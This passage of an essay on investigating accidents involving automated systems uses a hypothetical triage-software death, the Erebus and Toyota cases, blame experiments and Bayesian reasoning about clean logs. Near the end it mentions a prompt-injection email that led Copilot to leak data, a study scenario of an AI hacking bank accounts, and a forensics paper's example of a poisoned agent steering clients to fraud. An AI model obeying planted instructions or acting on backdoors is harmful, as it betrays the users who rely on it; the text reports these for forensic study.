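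Companies may also respond by changing what they record. If a court can order disclosure only of evidence that exists, a cautious lawyer might advise the vendor to record less. Alternatively, a vendor might record everything in a form that nobody can use. In Benavides, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted the plaintiffs' allegation that Tesla had deliberately produced some data in an unsearchable format. A rule that penalises only withheld records makes under-recording worse. Lawmakers can counter this by specifying a minimum log and treating its absence like a refusal to disclose.

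More logging also reduces the privacy of patients and bystanders. A complete record of the emergency department would include the symptoms of the thirteen other people waiting, and a car's cameras film everyone it passes. Court orders limit who sees confidential data in a lawsuit, but they don't stop someone from stealing it from a server beforehand. The best compromise is probably to keep detailed logs for a short time and automatically preserve the relevant part after a death or a crash. Tesla's snapshot worked roughly this way, although the company then failed to find it.

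### Who pays and what happened

Reversing the burden decides who pays when evidence is missing, but it does not supply that evidence. Suppose the vendor ignores a disclosure order and a court presumes that its software was defective. The family receives compensation, but nobody learns how the software treated the blank field, so engineers do not know what to fix and other hospitals do not know whether to stop using the system. If compensation costs less than an investigation, the vendor might pay several such claims and leave the code unchanged.

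A safety investigator could not adopt the court's presumption as a finding, and the nurse could not use it to prove that she was right to follow the ranking.

A burden rule could still help her before a disciplinary board. The hospital is accusing her, and it lost the logs. If its case depends on the software having worked and the board cannot tell whether it did, the hospital should lose on that point. The board would then clear her of ignoring the limits of a working system without declaring the system faulty. It could still find that she made a mistake the hospital can prove without the logs, such as skipping the second blood pressure reading.

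## The view that human error should not end an investigation

Suppose the hospital proves, without the logs, that the nurse skipped the second blood pressure reading. Safety scientists would begin their inquiry there by asking why a trained nurse missed a check that the protocol required, whereas many investigators would stop once they had identified the error and who made it.

Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and former airline pilot, argues that people do what seems reasonable to them at the time, given what they know and what else they have to do. Investigators should therefore reconstruct the situation as it looked before anyone knew the outcome. The nurse had fourteen patients waiting and a screen that ranked this man ninth, so she may have sensibly gone to others first. If investigators conclude only that she failed to take the reading, the next nurse will face the same conditions.

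The psychologist James Reason called such conditions latent. Designers and managers create them long before an accident, and they do no visible harm until something else goes wrong. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. In the triage case, the thin staffing and the software's treatment of blank fields both existed before the man walked in.

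The design researcher Donald Norman blames equipment and procedures more directly. In a passage quoted in *Operational failure or error?* (Harel, 2025), he says that investigators attribute over 90% of industrial accidents to human error, and that "if it was 5%, we might believe it". The figure is weaker evidence than he suggests. People run and maintain every industrial system, so almost any accident will include somebody's mistake, however good the equipment. Harel himself points to incentives. An operator is visible and easy to replace, while redesigning a system costs money, and the managers who would have to pay for it usually appoint the investigators. Harel's short summaries of famous disasters illustrate this argument but do not really test it, though the argument fits the hospital manager's draft well.

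Madeleine Elish, a researcher on automation and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

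### The Mount Erebus disaster

On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing trip to Antarctica, hit the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. According to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand (1981), the DC-10 was in clear air under a layer of cloud, about 1,500 feet above sea level. It was automatically following the route in its navigation computer.

That route had changed. Since 1978 the flight plan in the airline's ground computer had ended about 25 miles west of the American base, over the flat sea ice of McMurdo Sound. A member of the navigation staff had apparently typed a longitude of 164°48′ instead of 166°48′. Shortly before the flight, the navigation staff changed the entry to 166°58′ to correct what they later said they thought was an error of only 10 minutes of longitude. The change moved the end of the route by more than two degrees and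 put the mountain in the way, but nobody expressly told the crew about it.

The chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, found that the probable cause was "the decision of the captain to continue the flight at low level" when the crew were unsure of their position. A Royal Commission under Justice Peter Mahon then cleared the crew and blamed "those airline officials who programmed the aircraft to fly directly at Mt. Erebus" without telling the crew.

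Chippindale and Mahon both accepted that the crew had met a whiteout, in which rising snow-covered ground looks flat under even cloud. They disagreed about what the crew believed. Chippindale thought the cockpit recording captured mounting alarm from the two flight engineers, while Mahon found that neither engineer had expressed any doubt to the pilots. Mahon also accepted evidence from Captain Collins's wife and daughters that the captain had plotted the route on an atlas and maps the night before, and inferred that Collins must have had a print-out with the old coordinates.

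On this account, flying low made sense. Collins thought he was over flat ice, and other pilots on these trips had commonly flown down the Sound below the official minimum heights. He had never been to Antarctica, and Mahon believed that neither the airline nor the regulator had known about this kind of whiteout, so they could not have warned him. The navigation computer had followed its instructions exactly. An investigator looking only for a malfunction would have cleared the system and had only the captain left to blame.

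However, Mahon's "single dominant and effective cause" is hard to reconcile with Reason's picture of several failures lining up. Erebus is about 12,450 feet high, and the original plan required at least 16,000 feet over that area, so the aircraft would have cleared the mountain at the planned height. On the old route, it would presumably have missed the mountain even at 1,500 feet. The changed coordinates and the low flight therefore both contributed to the crash, whether or not Collins was to blame for flying low. Mahon still named a single cause, but he attributed it to the navigation office instead of the cockpit, and the navigation staff had made fairly ordinary mistakes of their own.

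He also accused the airline of trying to hide those mistakes through "an orchestrated litany of lies". The Court of Appeal held that he had no jurisdiction to make this finding and had breached natural justice, the rules of fair procedure, by making it. The court noted that the airline's managers could have answered the charge better if they had realised they were facing it when they gave evidence. It quashed Mahon's order that the airline pay part of the inquiry's costs. NZPA's *Privy Council dismisses Mahon appeal* put the amount at $150,000.

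In October 1983 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal. According to LawLink (2020), the court rejected the allegation of a planned deception and agreed that Mahon had been unfair, but recorded that the airline had admitted a series of "inexcusable blunders". No court formally removed the accusation from his report. The litigation was about how he had treated the airline, so it did not settle whether he or Chippindale was right about the cause. Mahon had worked hard to see the flight as the pilots saw it, but he had not given the managers a fair chance to explain their conduct.

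### How observers assign blame

Everyone who reads about flight 901 knows there was a mountain ahead. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people think the outcome of a historical episode was more likely if they already know it happened, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated a related outcome bias, when participants rated the same decision to operate as worse if the patient died.

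The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality on an X-ray and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them to excuse the expert who missed it. A board that knows about the ruptured artery will have similar trouble seeing the patient as a man with ordinary back pain.

Other researchers have studied whether observers favour machines over people. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had participants read about a car with a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who had to step in if the first made a mistake. When the secondary driver swerved needlessly and killed a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In other versions, the primary driver headed for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. Both had made a mistake, but participants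 blamed the human more than the machine.

This gap ran in the same direction in every experiment, but its size varied widely. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in the first two experiments, which used 786 and 382 online participants. It fell to 11 points when 375 people read more realistic stories laid out as newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points when Awad and colleagues repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the sample most like a real jury pool.

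*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people make allowances for a driver who could hardly have reacted. Each of the 250 participants received one of five stories in which a car suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but this did not reduce the blame they assigned. They also assigned about as much blame to a driver whose mind had wandered as to one who had chosen to browse the entertainment system.

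Newer studies extend the pattern beyond cars. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people judged scenarios about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake. Nothing in the scenarios showed which team member was responsible. Participants assigned a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human.

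Observers can also shift blame to people after first placing it on the machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in cases involving generative AI, and 36% gave some to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed it. Much of this shift was arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the rest raises every remaining share. But in 26 responses, the victim or user received more than that scaling would explain.

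Other experiments point the opposite way. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame and the user 45. When the user ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. Participants seem to have put more blame on whichever party chose the harmful means. However, when Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, participants gave a person who chose to hack 94 points, about 20 more than an AI that made the same choice.

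Doctors can gain some protection from liability by following AI advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and German doctors to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose for a cancer patient, who was then harmed. When the recommendation matched standard care, the American adults rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74, and the German doctors judged similarly. When the recommendation was non-standard, accepting and rejecting it were rated about equally reasonable.

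The experiments suggest a risk that people will blame the human too much in cases like the nurse's, where the machine made the first mistake and a person failed to correct it. They do not show that people always blame the human. Nearly all the participants were laypeople judging short invented stories, so trained investigators with records might do better. An average bias is a reason to make investigators write down what the nurse could have known and done before they decide how much to blame her, but it cannot show that a particular nurse is innocent.

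### What a supervisor can be expected to catch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it is a particular problem for anyone who watches a machine that rarely fails.

Beckers and colleagues review evidence that people supervising automated cars lose track of both the road and the car's behaviour, and need time to recover. A car that hands over control in an emergency may not give them that time. Supervisors can also trust the machine too much. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot that had malfunctioned earlier, despite a clearly marked exit. Htin adds that before Sriwijaya Air flight 182 crashed in 2021, the pilots failed for several minutes to notice what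 a faulty automatic throttle was doing to the engines.

People cannot always catch a software error by trying harder. Some diagnostic software detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, so a doctor cannot independently check its answer. The nurse could examine her patients, but if a proper check took four minutes, one round of all fourteen would take 56 minutes. She could reasonably be expected to notice a man turning grey in front of her, but not to discover from a ranked list that the software had read a blank field as a normal blood pressure.

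Htin would therefore require organisations to design the supervisor's job around what people can do. Software could flag outputs that are uncertain, and training could include examples of the software's failures. In some settings, the system could prompt supervisors to enter their judgement before it displays its answer. A nurse who had to estimate each patient's urgency first would be more likely to notice a surprising rank, though the extra step would slow a crowded department.

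Htin goes too far in suggesting that laws requiring human oversight may make operators automatically negligent. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a court can take human limits into account. But those limits do not excuse everything a supervisor does. Htin attributes the Tempe safety driver's streaming of a television show to the vigilance decrement, but the decrement explains a wandering mind better than a decision to watch a show.

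### Responsibility and "just culture"

If the nurse's error has a systemic explanation, so does everyone else's. The manager who left her alone with fourteen patients had a budget to meet, and the executives who set it were under pressure too. Taken far enough, this reasoning could leave nobody responsible for anything.

Supporters reply that explaining an act does not excuse it. Many hospitals and airlines use an approach called just culture, which sorts conduct by what the person intended and knew. The safety consultant David Marx popularised a version for health care in 2001. The table applies it to the skipped reading.

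| Conduct | What the nurse might have done | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She meant to take the reading but forgot when an alarm went off | Support her and add a reminder |
| Risky choice | She skipped it, as colleagues did on busy nights, and thought the danger was small | Coach her and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | She recognised a serious danger to the man and ignored it without good reason | Discipline her |

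The approach still holds individuals responsible while making most mistakes safe to report. It can also apply to managers. If the vendor had warned the hospital about blank fields and an executive had knowingly kept the software running without telling staff, that decision could be more reckless than anything the nurse did.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Reason suggested a substitution test, which asks whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. The test protects a nurse who followed normal practice on her ward, but colleagues who know that the man died may insist that they would have taken the reading. Dekker objects that someone has to decide which category conduct belongs in, so it matters a great deal who decides. A manager who set the staffing level has an interest in calling the skipped reading a choice.

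### Proof of recklessness

A systemic explanation needs evidence just as a finding of operator error does, though safety scientists sometimes write as if it did not. A hospital ward may be short of staff on hundreds of nights when nobody dies, so a shortage on the night of a death does not prove that it caused the death. James Reason himself warned that the search for distant causes could go too far. After an accident, it is as easy to find something wrong with any organisation as with what the operator did.

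Under this approach, the hospital would not punish the nurse for forgetting the reading or following a common shortcut, so it has one less reason to settle every doubt about the software. But if its managers want to call her reckless, they have to establish what she knew, which may depend on what the system showed her. If the screen warned her that the man's blood pressure was missing, ignoring the warning would count against her. If the software displayed the blank field as a normal reading, she may have thought that someone had already checked him. The overwritten logs might have shown which she saw. Without them or other good evidence of what was on her screen, a board could not find her reckless for ignoring a warning she may never have seen.

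## What the absence of a recorded fault can prove

The surviving half of the triage log contains no error message, and the hospital manager counts that against the nurse in the draft. The positions described so far differ on whether the manager should. Under the RAF's old rule, a clean record alone could never justify blaming a dead pilot, while a court that presumes computers work might not ask for the record at all. Accident investigators ask how likely a fault would have been to leave a trace. Their approach is the most useful because it lets them work out how strongly a clean log counts as evidence against a fault.

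The manager's elimination argument can fail if the list of causes is incomplete or if a fault happened but nobody recorded it.

### The ship and the submarine

English judges dealt with the first problem in *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)*, an insurance case that reached the House of Lords in 1985. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter reported that the 28-year-old ship sank in the Mediterranean in near-perfect weather after a hole two metres long and an inch wide suddenly opened in its side. The owners had to prove that a peril of the seas had sunk it, and they suggested a collision with a submarine. The alternative was wear and tear, though nobody could explain how it had made the hole.

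The trial judge, Mr Justice Bingham, found both theories extremely hard to believe. He chose the submarine theory, citing Sherlock Holmes's advice that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. The Lords reversed him. Lord Brandon said Bingham should have considered a "third alternative", that the evidence left him in doubt about the cause, in which case the owners had not proved their claim. Brandon added that Holmes's method works only if the investigator knows all the relevant facts, and that this ship lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole.

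Later courts have kept the rule and still reached findings on cause. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered a fire that might have started from an electric cable or from a cigarette dropped by Michael Nulty, an engineer who had since died. Oddy and MacDonald (2013), in *The burden of proof and competing theories on causation*, explain that the court held that a claimant cannot win merely by showing that its theory is the least unlikely. The court still upheld the finding against Nulty because the circumstantial evidence that he had dropped the cigarette was strong. The law firm CMS took the case as a sign that courts will rarely find it impossible to identify a cause.

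Keoghs' *Appeal court finds that the trial judge was entitled to remain agnostic* describes a claim that a defect had set a vehicle on fire. The judge accepted neither side's explanation, and the appeal court agreed that he only had to ask whether a defect was more likely than not.

The third alternative protects the nurse only if her accuser has the burden of proof.

### Fires with no accidental cause

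Fire investigators used to make an argument similar to the manager's, which they called negative corpus. If they could find no accidental cause for a fire, they concluded that somebody had set it. Fires often destroy the evidence of an accident, such as a faulty wire, so investigators who used this method were most likely to accuse somebody when the damage was worst.

The 2011 edition of NFPA 921, the main American guide to fire investigation, rejected the practice of negative corpus. In *The Death of Negative Corpus* (2012), the fire investigator Dennis Smith welcomed the decision and called the practice improper and unethical, but said parts of the profession still relied on it. A Canadian legal text, *Fire Investigation*, calls it "a clear violation of the scientific method".

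Investigators may still eliminate causes. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' summary, *Factsheet for NFPA 921*, the 2021 edition lets them name a cause if exactly one hypothesis survives testing against all the data. They must therefore test the arson hypothesis itself and cannot accept it just because they have ruled out other causes. The podcast Fire Investigation INFOCUS discusses a conviction in which nobody found an obvious ignition source in the debris, but there had been several separate small fires at knee height, and the investigator had reconstructed their timing with experimental burns. Several unconnected fires in one building are positive evidence of arson, unlike the mere absence of accidental causes.

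The equivalent for the nurse would be evidence about what she did, such as a record that she saw a warning and dismissed it.

### How much a clean log is worth

The second problem is that some faults leave no record, so a log that shows no fault makes one less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose investigators put the chance that a system fault caused the delay at 20% before opening the log. In 1,000 similar deaths, the system would be at fault in 200. If the surviving logs would show such a fault 60% of the time, 80 of those 200 deaths would have clean logs. The other 800 would too, assuming the logs never show a fault that did not occur. The system would therefore be at fault in 80 of the 880 deaths with clean logs, or about 9%.

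The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

chance of a fault after a clean log = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)],

where p is the chance of a fault before anyone checks and c is the catch rate, the share of faults that the surviving logs would show.

| Catch rate | Remaining chance of a fault, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
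| 96% | 1% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

A clean log is therefore always some evidence that the system was not at fault, but it can be very weak. To lower the probability of a fault from 20% to below 1%, the logs have to catch about 96% of faults. The civil inspector in the Chinook case thought he would probably have found a relevant malfunction if there had been one. That puts his catch rate somewhere above half, far from 96%.

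Missing records reduce the share of faults that a search can detect. Suppose the complete triage log would have shown 90% of faults, but half of it is missing. If the traces were equally likely to fall in either half, the surviving half would show 45%. Finding no trace there would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to only 12%. The drop would be smaller if the fault itself can stop the software from logging, because the trace is then more likely to be in the missing half.

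The catch rate also has to cover design faults, which an error log would not record. The software's treatment of blank fields is an example. If half of all system faults were design faults, a log that recorded every malfunction would still have a catch rate of only 50%.

Even a perfect log would not prove that the nurse was responsible. Suppose that of the 800 deaths without a system fault, 500 were caused by a nurse's error and 300 by something that involved neither the nurse nor the software, such as an artery that surgeons could not have repaired in time. Before anyone reads the log, the chance that the nurse caused the death is 50%. After a clean log with a 60% catch rate, it is 500 out of 880, or 57%. If the log catches every fault, it is 62.5%. These figures are invented and assume that each death has a single cause, but they show how little the manager learns about the nurse's responsibility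 from a clean software log.

### What clean tests show

The vendor might offer to make up for the lost entries by running the software again. If the software fails at a rate r, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so after 300 tests without a failure, investigators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 such tests, they can be equally confident that it is below about 0.1%.

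The tests have to be independent and resemble the conditions on the night in question. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, running one patient's record 300 times counts as one test. Many AI systems vary their answers, which makes repeated runs more informative but harder to interpret. Even 3,000 tests with complete patient records would not show how the software handles blank fields.

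A system that rarely fails can still be the more likely cause of an incident. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses, and a nurse makes an equally dangerous one once in 4,000. In a million uses, the software would make about 1,000 of these mistakes and nurses about 250. If investigators know only that one or the other caused a death, the software is four times as likely as the nurse to be responsible, even though it avoids such mistakes 99.9% of the time.

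A clean log makes a software fault less likely, but the software may still be the likelier cause. If the log catches 60% of the software's 1,000 mistakes, the other 400 leave no trace, which is still more than the nurse's 250. The two would be equally likely causes if the log caught 75%. To show by testing alone that the software fails less often than the nurse, the vendor would need about 12,000 tests without a failure.

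Investigators seldom have a reliable error rate for the person involved. When they compare a tested machine with a nurse who has not been tested, they may assume that people make more mistakes.

### How sure to be before blaming someone

A board that has estimated p, the chance that the nurse was to blame, can use John Kaplan's formula to decide whether it is high enough. The formula comes from comparing expected costs. If C1 is the cost of blaming her wrongly and C2 the cost of clearing her wrongly, blaming her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and clearing her has one of p × C2. Blaming her is the better choice only when

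p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2).

If C1 is nine times C2, the threshold is again 90%.

The 57% in the example would pass the ordinary civil test but fall far short of 90%. To reach 90%, the board would need evidence that ruled out all but about 55 of the 380 clean-log deaths that she did not cause. Better logs could rule out at most 80. To rule out enough of the others, the board would need different evidence, such as a surgeon's opinion on whether the man could have survived, or proof that the cuff was working.

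The formula also assumes that the board must either blame or clear her. If the board can instead record the cause as unproved and keep looking, it has even less reason to accept a weak elimination argument.

### The search for a fault in Toyota's throttle

The same problem arose on a national scale when Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. From the 2002 model year, the Camry used sensors and software in place of the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, which controls engine power. Inspections after these incidents typically found no failure in the throttle electronics or the brakes. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had traced some cases to sticking pedals and to floor mats that trapped the pedal, and it attributed many others to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In March 2010 it asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

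NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes how engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of the 2005 Camry's code and introduced electrical faults into benchtop copies of the system. They also tested six cars bought from drivers who had complained. Electromagnetic interference well above certification levels made some of the engines slow down or stall, but none sped up.

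NASA found two ways the throttle could theoretically open wide without leaving a diagnostic code. Two faults in the pedal sensors could produce the same signal as a driver pressing the pedal, if both had precisely the right electrical resistance and timing. The software in the main processor could also malfunction without the backup system detecting it. NASA found no evidence that either had happened and did not consider the electronics a likely cause, but it wrote that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur".

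The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that caution. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," he said, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

For the sensor faults, investigators had good reason to take the lack of evidence seriously. Only a very exact pair of faults could escape detection, so for every hidden pair there should have been many less exact pairs that set off a code. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports only 404 warranty claims with pedal-related codes among 3.4 million Camrys, and no sign of the double faults. The size of the fleet matters here because a single crashed car might have revealed nothing. This reasoning is much weaker for the software, where one error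 might open the throttle without any lesser fault first.

### The evidence for pedal error

NHTSA also had positive evidence about what drivers had done. In 2010 it inspected 58 crashes, choosing cars likely to contain an event data recorder, which stores readings from the last seconds before an impact. Six had no usable data, and 12 did not involve unintended acceleration. In one of the remaining 40, the pedal had caught on a floor mat. NHTSA concluded that the drivers in the other 39 had most likely pressed the wrong pedal.

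In 29 of those 39 crashes, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second or so. In 35 of the 39, pressure on the accelerator was steady or increasing. NHTSA's tests had also found that working brakes could overcome a fully open throttle, so it was hard to believe that a driver whose car was barely moving at the start had been braking hard from then on.

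The accelerator readings are not quite independent evidence, because they depend on the pedal sensors, and a false signal might look like a foot on the pedal. The brake readings are more convincing because they come from a separate switch. Together, the readings are good evidence that most of these drivers were mistaken.

The 40 crashes NHTSA examined cannot show that driver error caused every such incident. Even if NHTSA judged all 40 correctly and they were a random sample, an electronic cause could still account for up to 7.5% of such incidents under the 3/n rule. The sample was not random, and it could not include cars like the 2005 Camry, whose recorder stored nothing from before a crash. NASA said that nobody could accurately estimate how often pedal error was the cause.

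The National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a review by a committee of 16 experts, supported NHTSA's decision to close the investigation. But it warned that investigators who find pedal error should still ask whether the car contributed to it. NHTSA's testers had noticed that the 2002 Camry's accelerator and brake took somewhat similar effort to press, which could make them harder to tell apart by feel. If that confused drivers, the crashes involved an interface fault as well as human error, and no diagnostic code would have recorded that fault.

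### The Bookout verdict

In September 2007, a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout sped through an intersection in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. According to Koopman (2014), one of the two software experts who testified against Toyota, the company's lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. The plaintiffs cited 150 feet of skid marks as evidence that she had been braking against an open throttle.

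In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the other expert, Michael Barr, told the jury that his team had studied Toyota's code over about 18 months and found problems NASA had missed. Some critical data had no protection against corruption. Barr said NASA was wrong to believe that the main processor's memory could detect and correct its own errors. NASA also had not received the code for the chip that monitored the main processor.

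Barr's theory centred on Task X, his name for one of 24 programs that were all supposed to run continuously. Task X calculated how far to open the throttle, and most diagnostic codes depended on it. If corrupted memory stopped it, the throttle could stick open while the car lost much of its ability to record the fault. Restarting the engine would then remove the evidence. If Barr was right, the missing codes were almost no evidence against this failure.

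His case had gaps too. He conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and he relied partly on elimination, since inspectors had found no trapped floor mat or mechanical problem. He also said that a separate check would cut the throttle if the driver pressed or fully released the brake after Task X stopped. His explanation therefore requires that Bookout was already pressing the brake when Task X stopped and never fully released it. A participant in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, an email discussion among safety engineers, wrote that the trial had revealed plausible ways for the software to cause such an event but nothing that directly linked them to this crash.

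In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault* reported that no jury had previously accepted an electronic cause. Toyota had won three earlier trials, according to *Jury Finds Reckless Disregard in Toyota Unintended Acceleration Death*. The company settled hours after the verdict, before the jury could set punitive damages, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota.

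The verdict is consistent with NASA's report. NASA looked for a likely explanation of thousands of complaints, while the jury had to decide what had probably happened in one crash, where the evidence included skid marks. Electronics could be a rare cause overall and still be the best explanation for Bookout's accident. But the link between Task X and her car was an inference from what the software could do. Barr's work is more convincing as a reason not to rule out a software fault than as proof that one caused the crash.

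### Measuring the catch rate

Much of this dispute was about how often a throttle fault would leave a trace. Engineers can measure that by causing known faults on purpose and counting how many the system records. Barr presented tests of this kind. For 15 of the 24 programs, the car failed in at least one trial to detect that the program had stopped running. Those tests measured whether safety features reacted, not whether a log survived. They also did not establish how often each program would fail in ordinary driving.

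The hospital could commission a similar experiment on a copy of the triage software. Engineers would introduce blank fields, outdated readings, software crashes and other known faults, then delete the same half of the log that the server overwrote. An investigator who did not know where the faults were would try to find them in the remaining half. By the 3/n rule, if the investigator found all of 75 representative faults, the catch rate would be at least 96% with 95% confidence, enough to lower a 20% chance of a system fault to about 1%. If the investigator missed one, the engineers would need about 120 faults to support the same claim.

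The vendor should not choose the faults alone, because its engineers are likely to pick those that the log was designed to record. Even an independent team can introduce only the faults it thinks of, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high for faults it did not anticipate. The hospital also needs the version of the software that was running on the night the man died. If the vendor has since replaced it and kept no copy, the manager cannot reliably estimate the catch rate and should not use the clean log to blame the nurse.

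## What can be reconstructed from an AI system with incomplete logs

Tests on a copy of the triage software can show what it tends to do, but investigators have to reconstruct one particular run to find out what it did on the night the man died. If nobody can do that reliably, a board that requires near certainty that the software was not at fault before blaming a nurse will hardly ever blame one, even if she was careless. Air Vice Marshal Day made the same complaint about the RAF's rule.

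Suppose the triage software is an AI agent, a system in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. It looks up each patient's records, runs a separate risk calculator and writes the ranking that appears on the nurse's screen.

### What a full record would contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the records investigators would need. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for every run, would show whether the model had instructions for handling missing values. The user input would show what staff had typed in about the man. Retrieved documents, such as clinic notes, might be outdated or belong to another patient. The log of tool calls would show what the agent sent to the risk calculator and what came back, including any error.

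Investigators also need the exact model version, so that they test the right software, and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a line in that reasoning such as "blood pressure normal" would suggest where the mistake began.

The paper sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are present in every run and include the training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular run, such as an ambiguous request or a tool that is out of service. Either can lead to the third group, cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks information, misreads it, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly. The paper uses "cognitive" for visible flaws in behaviour and does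 not assume that agents think as people do.

In the triage case, the scaffolding might have changed the blank blood pressure field to a normal value before the model received it, the records server might have timed out, or the model might have received the blank and disregarded it. Any of these could put the man ninth, so investigators cannot tell from the ranking alone which one happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. A log of the model alone could therefore mislead investigators about where the failure began.

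Outsiders who see only part of an AI system's record may be unable to determine why it failed. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the public advisories left it unclear whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own, or had identified them and complied anyway. Outsiders would need the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out.

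### What investigators can establish at each level of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* argues that conclusions depend first on what an investigator can reach.

Investigators with white-box access have the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. They can compare the weights with a known good copy, trace behaviour to particular training examples and look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger somebody built in. According to the paper, these techniques can indicate a cause in large models but do not prove it.

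With grey-box access, investigators can see the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool records, but not the model itself. They can use these records to reconstruct how a planted instruction or a corrupted document entered a run. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs, so they can show that a system behaves harmfully but usually can't show why.

The paper illustrates this with an invented case in which a financial adviser's AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider concludes with high confidence that poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. The advice firm reaches only medium confidence, after showing that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator without access to the model has to experiment on a substitute, and cannot determine whether the cause was in the model or its inputs. The regulator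 later learns that the provider has already updated the original model. The paper presents its procedure as an initial framework that still needs testing on real investigations.

In the triage case, the vendor would have white-box access and the hospital grey-box access. The disciplinary board would see only inputs and outputs unless one of them cooperated. The exact text the model received that night is lost immediately if nobody logs it. The weights and training data last for years, but they stay with the vendor. The board could easily have to decide the nurse's case without the text, the weights or the training data.

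Most of the causes on the paper's list involve an attack or an unwanted change, such as poisoned data, injected instructions or gradual drift. The paper adds a null hypothesis, that a faithfully working model produced the harm without any attack. A system can be at fault without malfunctioning, and ruling out tampering makes that explanation more likely. This matters a great deal to the nurse, because the vendor could truthfully report that nobody had tampered with the model and that its weights had not changed, and the hospital's manager could take this to mean that the software was sound.

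### How often investigators find the fault

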